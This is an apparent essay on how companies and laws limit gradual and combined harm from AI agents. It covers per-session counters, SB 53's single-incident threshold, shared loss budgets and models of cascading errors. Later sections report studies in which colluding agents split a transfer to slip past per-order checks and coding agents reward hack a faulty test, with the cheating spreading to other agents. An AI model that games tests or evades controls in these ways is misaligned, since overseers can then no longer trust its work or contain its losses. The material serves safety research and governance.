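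The company could choose a horizon that matches the job, or let the limit grow with the horizon. A limit of 55 cents per step allows $550 of waste over 1,000 steps and $660 over 1,200, and the chance of a breach at 1,200 steps is then only about 0.02%. This removes the sudden jump, but the company no longer promises a fixed cap on total waste. Over 100,000 steps, the same rule allows $55,000. That makes sense if the agent draws on a budget that the company refills every month, but not if it draws on a reserve that nobody refills, or if a few irreplaceable records are lost each day. The company therefore has to know which kind of harm it faces before it can choose the limit.

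### Where no step makes the difference

A company can at least count dollars. Human oversight is harder, because no single step takes it from adequate to inadequate.

Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful requests, and that rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point every working day. After three years it is 20%, and nobody could say which day mattered. To detect the drop from 90% to 89.9% with reasonable confidence, a company would have to plant about 1.4 million harmful requests before that day and as many after it.

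The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar situation in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,000 settings above zero, so close together that he can't feel the difference between one and the next. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each increase looks like a good deal, because he gets the money and feels no worse. If he keeps accepting, he will eventually be in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero.

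A manager who drops one small check each week is in much the same position. Each change saves time and does no visible harm. Unlike Quinn's man, the manager can usually restore what was dropped, as long as the company still has people who know how to do the checks.

The steps must make a difference somewhere. If the man rated his pain many times at every setting, his average rating would have to rise at some point, since it is low at 0 and high at 1,000. The reviewer, too, gets slightly worse each day. But knowing that every step is slightly worse than the last doesn't tell anyone which step makes oversight inadequate.

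Quinn's solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more increase will still look attractive when he gets there. This is the best argument for putting a limit on a vague harm. Few people object to a speed limit of 50 miles an hour on the grounds that 51 is hardly more dangerous. A company should likewise decide how much oversight it needs before it starts giving any up.

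The man who decides to stop at setting 15 is trying to stay far away from setting 1,000. He doesn't believe that 16 would be a catastrophe or that 14 is harmless. The limit is a means of controlling the damage, but a verifier who reports only whether the agent crossed it treats the limit as the goal.

The choice of limit can also decide the result. Suppose reasonable people at the company disagree about whether the office agent should be allowed to waste $450, $500 or $550 over 1,000 steps. The chance of a breach is 99.9% with a $450 limit, 49% with a $500 limit and 0.07% with a $550 limit. By contrast, if the company values its records at $5,000, every limit below $5,000 on the loss from deleting them gives the same 9.5% chance of a breach.

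Philosophers who study vague words use a method called supervaluation, which treats a vague statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line, and as false if it is false on all of them. A verifier could likewise call an agent safe only if it passes every limit that reasonable people would propose, and unsafe only if it fails them all. The office agent passes some of these limits and fails others, and the company should know that before it treats a pass at $550 as reassuring.

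Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), raise a different difficulty. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that very slightly increases the current running through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one press, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself.

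A counter handles gradual harm well if it scores each step's damage above zero. If the company scores only the harm that somebody notices, a thousand unnoticed harms add up to zero. The step that completes a bad prefix may also be no worse than the steps before it. In the example, the torturer whose button takes the pain past some limit has done nothing worse than the others. Similarly, a company that investigates only the step at which its agent crossed the limit may find an ordinary $1 purchase and learn nothing about the habit that caused the breach.

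### Starting the count again

A counter also misses gradual harm if somebody keeps resetting it. Suppose the company limits the office agent to $550 of waste per 1,000-step session, and the counter resets each session. After 100 sessions, the agent has wasted about $50,000, but there is still a 93% chance that no session has breached its limit.

If each session has a damage limit of *L*, an agent can do up to *N* × *L* of damage in *N* sessions without a breach. This can happen even if the agent isn't hiding anything. Software often starts a fresh session for each task, and an engineer who adds a limit will probably attach it to the session because that is where the data is. The same thing happens if the company splits one job among several agents and gives each its own counter.

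Recording harm by incident also resets the count. A company that investigates only losses above $10,000 may never look at a thousand losses of $100, because it treats each one as a separate incident. Some of the first laws on catastrophic AI risk apply their thresholds to each incident in the same way.

### "A single incident"

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that, in "a single incident", a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people" or in causing over $1 billion in property losses.

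In that incident, the model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

A model that stole $2 billion in one attack would clearly exceed the threshold, but one that stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies might not. The act doesn't define "incident", so a state lawyer could argue that all the thefts arose from a single incident, the model's escape from its developer. The developer could reply that there were 2,000 incidents, each a thousandth of the size the act requires.

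An earlier draft would have made the state's argument much easier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, quotes the draft as saying "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Two thousand thefts by one model look a lot like a course of conduct. By September, legislators had removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) reports that they narrowed various definitions to address opponents' concerns, but its list of changes doesn't include this one. It also applies the single-incident condition to deaths and injuries as well as property, though the act's grammar leaves this slightly unclear.

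The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and the same phrase, which it took from California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's law almost word for word, and that legislators then won a few stronger provisions. The rewritten version became law on March 27, 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

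The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a "serious incident" from a "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 3* defines both. A serious incident is an event or malfunction that leads to harm such as a person's death or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A systemic risk, which doesn't have to involve an incident, is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on things like public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

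| Law | Term | How much harm | Must it come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | Yes |
| New York | Catastrophic risk | The same | Yes |
| EU | Serious incident | One death is enough, as is other serious harm | Yes |
| EU | Systemic risk | "Significant impact", with no number | No |

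The EU's idea of systemic risk covers gradual harm much better. *Recital 110*, part of the act's explanatory text, includes harm to democratic processes and notes that the risk grows with a model's reach. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists "loss of control" as a risk that every signatory must consider. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could happen over years. The code's list of features that contribute to a systemic risk includes being hard to reverse, but it also includes high speed, which a slow harm lacks.

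The drawback is vagueness, since nobody can calculate whether a harm has a "significant impact" in the way they can count to 50. The EU's definition of a serious incident has a similar problem. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the definition's undefined and vague terms.

There is also a good case for California's single-incident condition. Without it, every widely used model would eventually pass the property threshold, just as the office agent eventually passes any fixed limit. A model with a billion users would pass it by costing each of them a little over $1. The term "catastrophic risk" would then apply to every popular model and would no longer help anyone find the dangerous ones.

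A reporting deadline also needs an incident to count from. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. They could hardly meet such a deadline for a harm that nobody can date. The EU's code calls for start and end dates but allows approximate ones. This suits slow harm better, but it also gives companies more room to argue about when the harm began.

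One attack is also easier to trace to one model than thousands of small losses that may have other causes. California's legislators were following an expert group's advice to concentrate on risks beyond those that society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. Small frauds existed long before AI, and other laws already cover them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, objecting to the bill's protections for whistleblowers, wrote that "a brightline threshold is needed for what activity is covered". Companies have the same interest in knowing what counts as catastrophic.

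These are good reasons to require some connection between the harms, but not to require that all the harm come from one event. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have excluded a billion unrelated losses of $1 and still included 2,000 thefts by one escaped model. EU law shows that such a rule is workable. Its definition of "widespread infringement" can combine harmful acts in at least three member states if the same operator commits them at the same time and they share features such as the same unlawful practice.

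### What to add to the limit

The simplest remedy is to set several limits. The table shows the chance that each of the three policies exceeds limits of 100, 250 and 1,000 units.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 250 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1% | 0 |

If the company tolerates a 2% chance of exceeding 100, a 1% chance of exceeding 250 and a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1,000, only policy A meets all three limits. The extra limits need little more computing, because a counter that goes up to 1,000 already passes 100 and 250. But the company now has to justify three tolerances, and the original problem returns above 1,000, because 1,001 and 10,000 both count only as exceeding the limit.

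The company could also report the counter's value instead of only whether it has reached the limit. While the agent is running, a manager learns far more from "249 out of 250" than from "no breach". Before deployment, a verifier who knows the agent's policy has to calculate the probability of each counter value anyway, so publishing them all takes no extra calculation. This is harder for a guarantee that covers every policy, because no single policy is the worst at every limit. For example, policy C is the most likely to exceed 100, but policy B is the most likely to exceed 1,000.

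Regular reports would help regulators for the same reason. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The trade groups called this schedule unnecessary and warned that the summaries could leak to criminals or foreign adversaries. Leaks are a real concern, but a running total of small losses would reveal much less than a description of a model's weaknesses. The larger problem is that the summaries only have to cover catastrophic risk, so the single-incident condition limits them too.

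CVaR accounts for the size of a loss, and it correctly ranks B as far worse than A. But when calculated over the worst 1% of cases, it also ranks C as slightly better than A, because it leaves out the other 99%. Averaging over a larger share of cases changes the order, and the mathematics does not determine which share is right. C ranks as worse than A once the share exceeds about 1.04%, but as worse than B only once it exceeds about 40%.

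Bounding both CVaR and expected damage is safer. If the company requires expected damage of at most 50 and a CVaR of at most 1,000, A passes both tests, B fails both, and C fails only the test on expected damage. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that their polynomial-time method for CVaR also handles this combination for a single measure of loss, although if the loss is a running total, the model first needs a counter to track it. Software can't enforce either bound on a running agent, because no single run can violate them.

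A rolling window is the best remedy for resets. Suppose an agent wastes $500 in the last 500 steps of one session, another $500 in the first 500 steps of the next, and nothing otherwise. Each session's total is $500, which stays under the $550 limit. The total over a window of the latest 1,000 steps, counted across sessions, reaches $1,000 and exceeds it. The window also keeps the same meaning however long the agent runs.

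A limit on losses within a window can't catch a slow, steady loss. An agent that wasted exactly $500 in every 1,000 steps would never exceed a limit of $550 per 1,000 steps, but after a million steps it would have wasted $500,000. The company therefore needs a second limit, on the total wasted since deployment, and someone has to review that total and decide whether the agent is still worth running. A legislature could similarly keep the single-incident threshold and add one for a connected course of conduct over any 12 months.

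## Harms that combine irreversible events with accumulation

Some harms combine sudden events with gradual accumulation. A company may be able to absorb any one irreversible act by its agents but not a hundred of them. Slow damage that does little harm by itself can also make a sudden disaster much more likely. A company that sets separate limits for sudden and slow losses can still miss both combinations.

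### Fifty buyers and one price alert

Suppose a company has 50 purchasing agents, each buying supplies for one product line. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate permanent losses of $250,000 in a trading day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate what happens when a price alert gives every agent a good reason to buy at once.

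On a quiet day, the simulated agents together propose about 25 purchases. The alert prompts about 125 more within a twentieth of a day. A typical purchase costs about $15,000, and the company recovers an average of 75% of the price, for instance through refunds. Software checks each purchase against the order cap and the agent's rate limit. In all 300 runs, the software approved every purchase and the company lost more than it could tolerate. The average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance.

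The proposed remedy is a budget that all the agents share. Before a purchase goes through, software that the agents can't control estimates how much of the money the company could lose for good. It adds this charge to a running total *K* and allows the purchase only if

$$K + c_{0.95}(e) \le B$$

Here *B* is the budget, and the charge *c*₀.₉₅(*e*) is the 95th percentile of the permanent loss from purchase *e*. In the simulation, the charge is 52% of the price. The total is a cost counter for the whole fleet, but it adds a cautious estimate of the loss before each act instead of the actual loss afterwards.

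With the budget set at $250,000, losses stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 0.48 times the tolerance. The average was this low because each dollar spent counts as 52 cents against the budget but loses the company an average of 25 cents, so a fully used budget corresponds to about $120,000 of losses.

| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Separate checks on each purchase | 2.4 |
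| Separate checks, with attackers splitting a transfer | 3.9 |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses instantly | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses 50 time steps late | 2.2 |
| Shared budget | 0.48 |

The circuit breaker stops every agent once observed losses reach the tolerance. The rush of buying lasts only 50 time steps, so a breaker with a 50-step delay does little good. Even with no delay, losses exceed the tolerance, because the breaker reacts to a purchase that the company can no longer reverse.

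In the splitting attack, colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the separate checks, and all of it went through. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely they split it, because the charge depends on the total amount, not the number of orders. But the charge for that $459,000 was about $239,000, which used up nearly the whole budget and left little for honest purchases. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the attackers' total to $200,000. The attackers could still get more through by waiting for the budget to refill each period. When they spread a campaign over three periods, 72% of it got through.

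Separate checks were enough for 10 agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. These multiples grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the tolerance at $250,000. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate larger losses, so the 48-fold figure is partly a result of that fixed tolerance. Still, checking purchases one at a time is a real problem because it can't detect when their combined losses are too large.

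The budget also blocks useful work. It allowed all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of those the alert prompted, and afterwards ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Letting an authority approve up to 50 extra purchases restored 93% of the later work and added $75,000 of known exposure. Doubling the budget was a worse solution because it raised average losses close to the tolerance, and losses exceeded the tolerance in a third of runs.

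### Charging for losses that come together

The simulated budget worked because its charges were accurate. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and the ledger did not show it. When they quadrupled the charges, the agents could carry out only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. Overcharging is the safer mistake because somebody would soon notice it.

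Losses that happen together are harder to price. If the agents all buy the same material during a price spike and later try to resell it at once, the resale price falls and each agent recovers less than it would have alone. In a simulation where a shared event cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. If every purchase on a full ledger had this lower recovery rate, the ledger would record $250,000 while the losses averaged about $360,000.

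Raising the charges when the event begins works only if the company detects it almost immediately. With a delay of 5 time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of 10 was no better than having no detector. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call pricing the central open problem. Their charges came from the simulation's own rules, but a real company would have to estimate them.

Agents seem to act alike when they encounter the same input. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same outside action. The benchmarks don't measure whether the resulting losses are also harder to recover, which is the factor that caused the budget to be exceeded.

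The formula for the charge can also miss rare disasters. If a step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting records worth $5,000, the loss is zero in more than 95% of cases, so the charge is zero. The office agent could take 1,000 such steps, with a 9.5% chance of a deletion, without using any of its budget. Charging the expected loss would add 50 cents per step, or $500 in total.

Charging the CVaR over the worst 5% of cases would add $10 to the ledger per step. For a fixed list of actions, the CVaR of the total can't exceed the sum of the separate CVaRs, however the losses are correlated, so the ledger can safely add them up. But 1,000 steps would then use $10,000 of the budget to cover records worth $5,000. The method also assumes that each estimate already accounts for the shared event. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept that their percentile may be the wrong measure and note that CVaR, which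 they call "expected shortfall", behaves better when losses add up.

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose a budget for the expected number of rule violations across a company's agents. A budget of 0.1 means the company tolerates, at any moment, an expected 0.1 tasks that break a rule. The probability of a violation can depend on everything an agent has done in its task and on what other agents have done. For example, an email to an outsider is riskier if the agent has just read confidential data.

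Expected numbers of violations can be added even when the violations are correlated, so this budget avoids one difficulty with percentiles. But an expected 0.1 violations could mean a 10% chance of one violation or a 0.2% chance that all 50 agents commit one at the same time. The second is much closer to a catastrophe. Kaptein and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well anyone could estimate the probabilities.

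### A ledger that increased harm

Keeping a running total can also make a system less safe. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe software that decides how closely to check each of an agent's actions. It can let the action run directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. An optional ledger limits the estimated harm from the actions that run directly:

$$\sum_t D_t\,\bar{r}_t \le B_H$$

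*D*ₜ is 1 if the action at step *t* runs directly and 0 otherwise. The estimate *r̄*ₜ is the chance that the action fails multiplied by how serious the failure would be. The software has to check any action that would push the total over the budget *B*_H before running it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected harm from the unchecked actions stays within the budget if no estimate is lower than the true expected harm. In their simulation, the estimate was too low in 54% of the unchecked steps. This is unsurprising, because even a good estimate will often be slightly too low. Overestimating on purpose would make low estimates less common, but it would also use up the budget sooner.

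With the same amount of computing for checks, the software had serious failures in 7.02% of runs without the ledger and 11.82% of runs with it. Once the ledger's budget ran out, the software had to check low-risk actions late in the run, which left less computing for checking dangerous ones. The ledger also did not count harm from checked actions, which made up about half of the total harm.

Part of the difference came from human approval. The version with the ledger sent 4.3% of actions to a person for approval, compared with 8.7% for the version without it. With the same number of approvals, the two versions did about equally well. The ledger therefore saved people some work but didn't reduce harm. Zhang and colleagues assumed how effective each kind of check would be, so the effect could be larger or smaller with real checks.

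The two ledgers performed so differently because the harms were different. In the purchasing fleet, no single purchase is a disaster and the harm depends on the total, so refusing the purchase that would break the limit prevents the harm. In CASEL's simulation, a run counts as harmful if it contains even one serious failure, so limited checking is best used on the most dangerous action, whatever the running total. An irreversible act that would be intolerable by itself needs its own check, even if the company also keeps a ledger.

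### A hazard that rises

In the second combination, the damage builds up slowly but the disaster is sudden. Let *h*ₜ be the hazard at step *t*, the probability that the disaster happens at that step if it hasn't happened yet. The chance of a disaster within *H* steps is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{H}(1-h_t)$$

Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and reviewers catch 99% of the errors. The hazard of an uncaught error is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 per step, and the chance of at least one uncaught error over 1,000 steps is about 9.5%. Now suppose the reviewers' catch rate falls steadily to 80% by the last step, as it might if they grow tired or approve requests out of habit. The hazard at the last step is then 20 times as high as at the start, and the chance of at least one uncaught error over the 1,000 steps rises to about 65%.

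| Steps | Catch rate stays at 99% | Catch rate falls steadily to 80% by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 250 | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 25% |
| 750 | 7.2% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 65% |

A company could have both kinds of specification and still miss how a falling catch rate raises the risk. Suppose it requires the chance of an uncaught error to be at most 10%, and the catch rate never to fall below 80%. A verifier who assumes the catch rate stays at its starting value calculates a risk of 9.5%, so the agent passes the first test. The catch rate ends at exactly 80%, so the agent passes the second test too.

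A short trial wouldn't reveal the problem either. Over the first 100 steps the true risk is 1.9% instead of 1.0%, and a company would need thousands of trials to detect the difference. Baheri and Wei's certificate would be wrong in the same way if its logs came from the early steps and none of its yes-or-no facts recorded how well the reviewers were doing.

The solution is to include the catch rate in the state, so that the probability of reaching the bad state can change with it. A simpler method is to keep a running total of the hazard. When each *h*ₜ is small,

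$$\Pr(\text{disaster within } H \text{ steps}) \approx 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{H} h_t\right)$$

To keep the risk below 10%, the company has to stop the agent before the total reaches about 0.105. That takes about 1,050 steps if the catch rate stays at 99%, but only about 285 if it falls as in the example. To know when to stop, somebody has to keep measuring the catch rate, for instance with planted errors.

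Most uncaught errors aren't disasters. If 1 in 100 is, the risk of a disaster over 1,000 steps rises from about 0.1% to 1%. A company might accept either risk, but it should know that the estimate it made at the start is ten times too low.

### One decisive event or a slow build-up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of slow damage followed by sudden disaster to civilization. The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity or its long-term potential, as "a single decisive event", so he excludes events that are that bad only in combination. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause such a catastrophe by accumulation, with smaller harms wearing down society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices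 and mass unemployment have weakened institutions for years. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Formally, this is a hazard that rises with accumulated damage and ends in an absorbing state. The collapse is a decisive event, so Kasirzadeh and Ord differ more about what leads to the catastrophe than about what it is. This difference matters because a government that watched only for an extremely powerful AI system could miss the years of damage that made a cyberattack catastrophic. The claim that society could not recover is less well supported. Critics can object that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. This is a good reason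 to think a collapse could spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that nobody could be certain a totalitarian takeover was permanent just after it happened, even if it seemed to be.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Damage can also raise the hazard for a while and then fade. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models an agent whose past errors make new ones more likely. It distinguishes errors about the state of a project from invalid actions. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, but the step was in a file it had inspected.

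The rate of errors of type *i* at time *t* is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + \sum_j \sum_{n:\,t_{j,n}<t} \phi_{ij}(t-t_{j,n})$$

The baseline μᵢ is the rate with no earlier errors, and *t*ⱼ,ₙ is the time of the *n*th error of type *j*. Each past error adds φᵢⱼ to the rate, an amount that shrinks as the error gets older. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process, or a self-exciting process, and also use it to model earthquakes and their aftershocks.

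Suppose there is one type of error and each error directly triggers an average of *m* more. If *m* is below 1, a chain started by one error contains an average of 1/(1 − *m*) errors, including the first, which is 2 when *m* is 0.5 and 10 when *m* is 0.9. If *m* is above 1, a single error can start a chain that never ends.

The chains make the total number of errors harder to predict even when they die out. Suppose a company expects 100 errors over a long job. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so a limit of 130 errors is three standard deviations above the mean. If *m* is 0.5 and the expected total is still 100, the standard deviation is about 20, so the same limit is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

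A verifier can still use a Markov model if the state includes a memory of recent errors. For this memory, Yan and colleagues use quantities that go up by one at each error and then decay, much like damage that partly heals. Including it improved predictions both in 163 sessions of coding agents and in 950 runs from a benchmark, and the 90% intervals for the improvement exclude zero.

This is only moderate evidence that errors cause more errors. The coding test used 52 errors with provisional labels, and Yan and colleagues had explored other versions of the model first. Errors would also cluster if some tasks were harder than others, although the comparison model included some contextual information. Experiments that plant errors are better evidence of cause. Yan and colleagues cite one by Sinha and colleagues in which adding mistakes to a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate,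 except in the versions that reason before answering.

Yan and colleagues also simulated a supervisor who can take control from an agent and later give it back. When errors triggered others at half the baseline strength, the learned policy kept a human in control for 0.9% of the time if the agent started in control. The share rose to 46.4% at baseline strength and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. The right amount of supervision therefore depends heavily on how strongly errors trigger others, which companies rarely measure. The simulation assumes that the supervisor sees each error immediately and that checking makes errors less likely to spread. With a delay, several more errors could occur before anyone took over.

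### Cheating that passes between agents

One agent's misconduct can also raise the hazard for other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on coding agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which broke its instructions.

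Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier work, including whether an automated check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat.

Testing agents one at a time would therefore greatly underestimate the risk to a team. If 16 agents each had a 7% chance of cheating, we would expect about one to cheat, with a 69% chance that at least one did. If the check accepted that cheat and the other agents saw it, nearly all of them could cheat in the next round.

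Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time if at least one neighbor had cheated and 2% if none had. Some of the increase may have had another cause, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

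Catching a cheat didn't undo its influence. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, but the agents could still see how the cheat worked. In Yan and colleagues' model, an error's influence fades with time, whereas a cheat in a shared file can keep influencing agents until somebody removes the file.

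Warnings worked better when they came early. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already marked it as accepted. A company that wants to stop the spread has to act before its own system approves the first cheat.

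Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. But in another experiment, where agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

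Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary work. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests checking whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops other agents from copying them.
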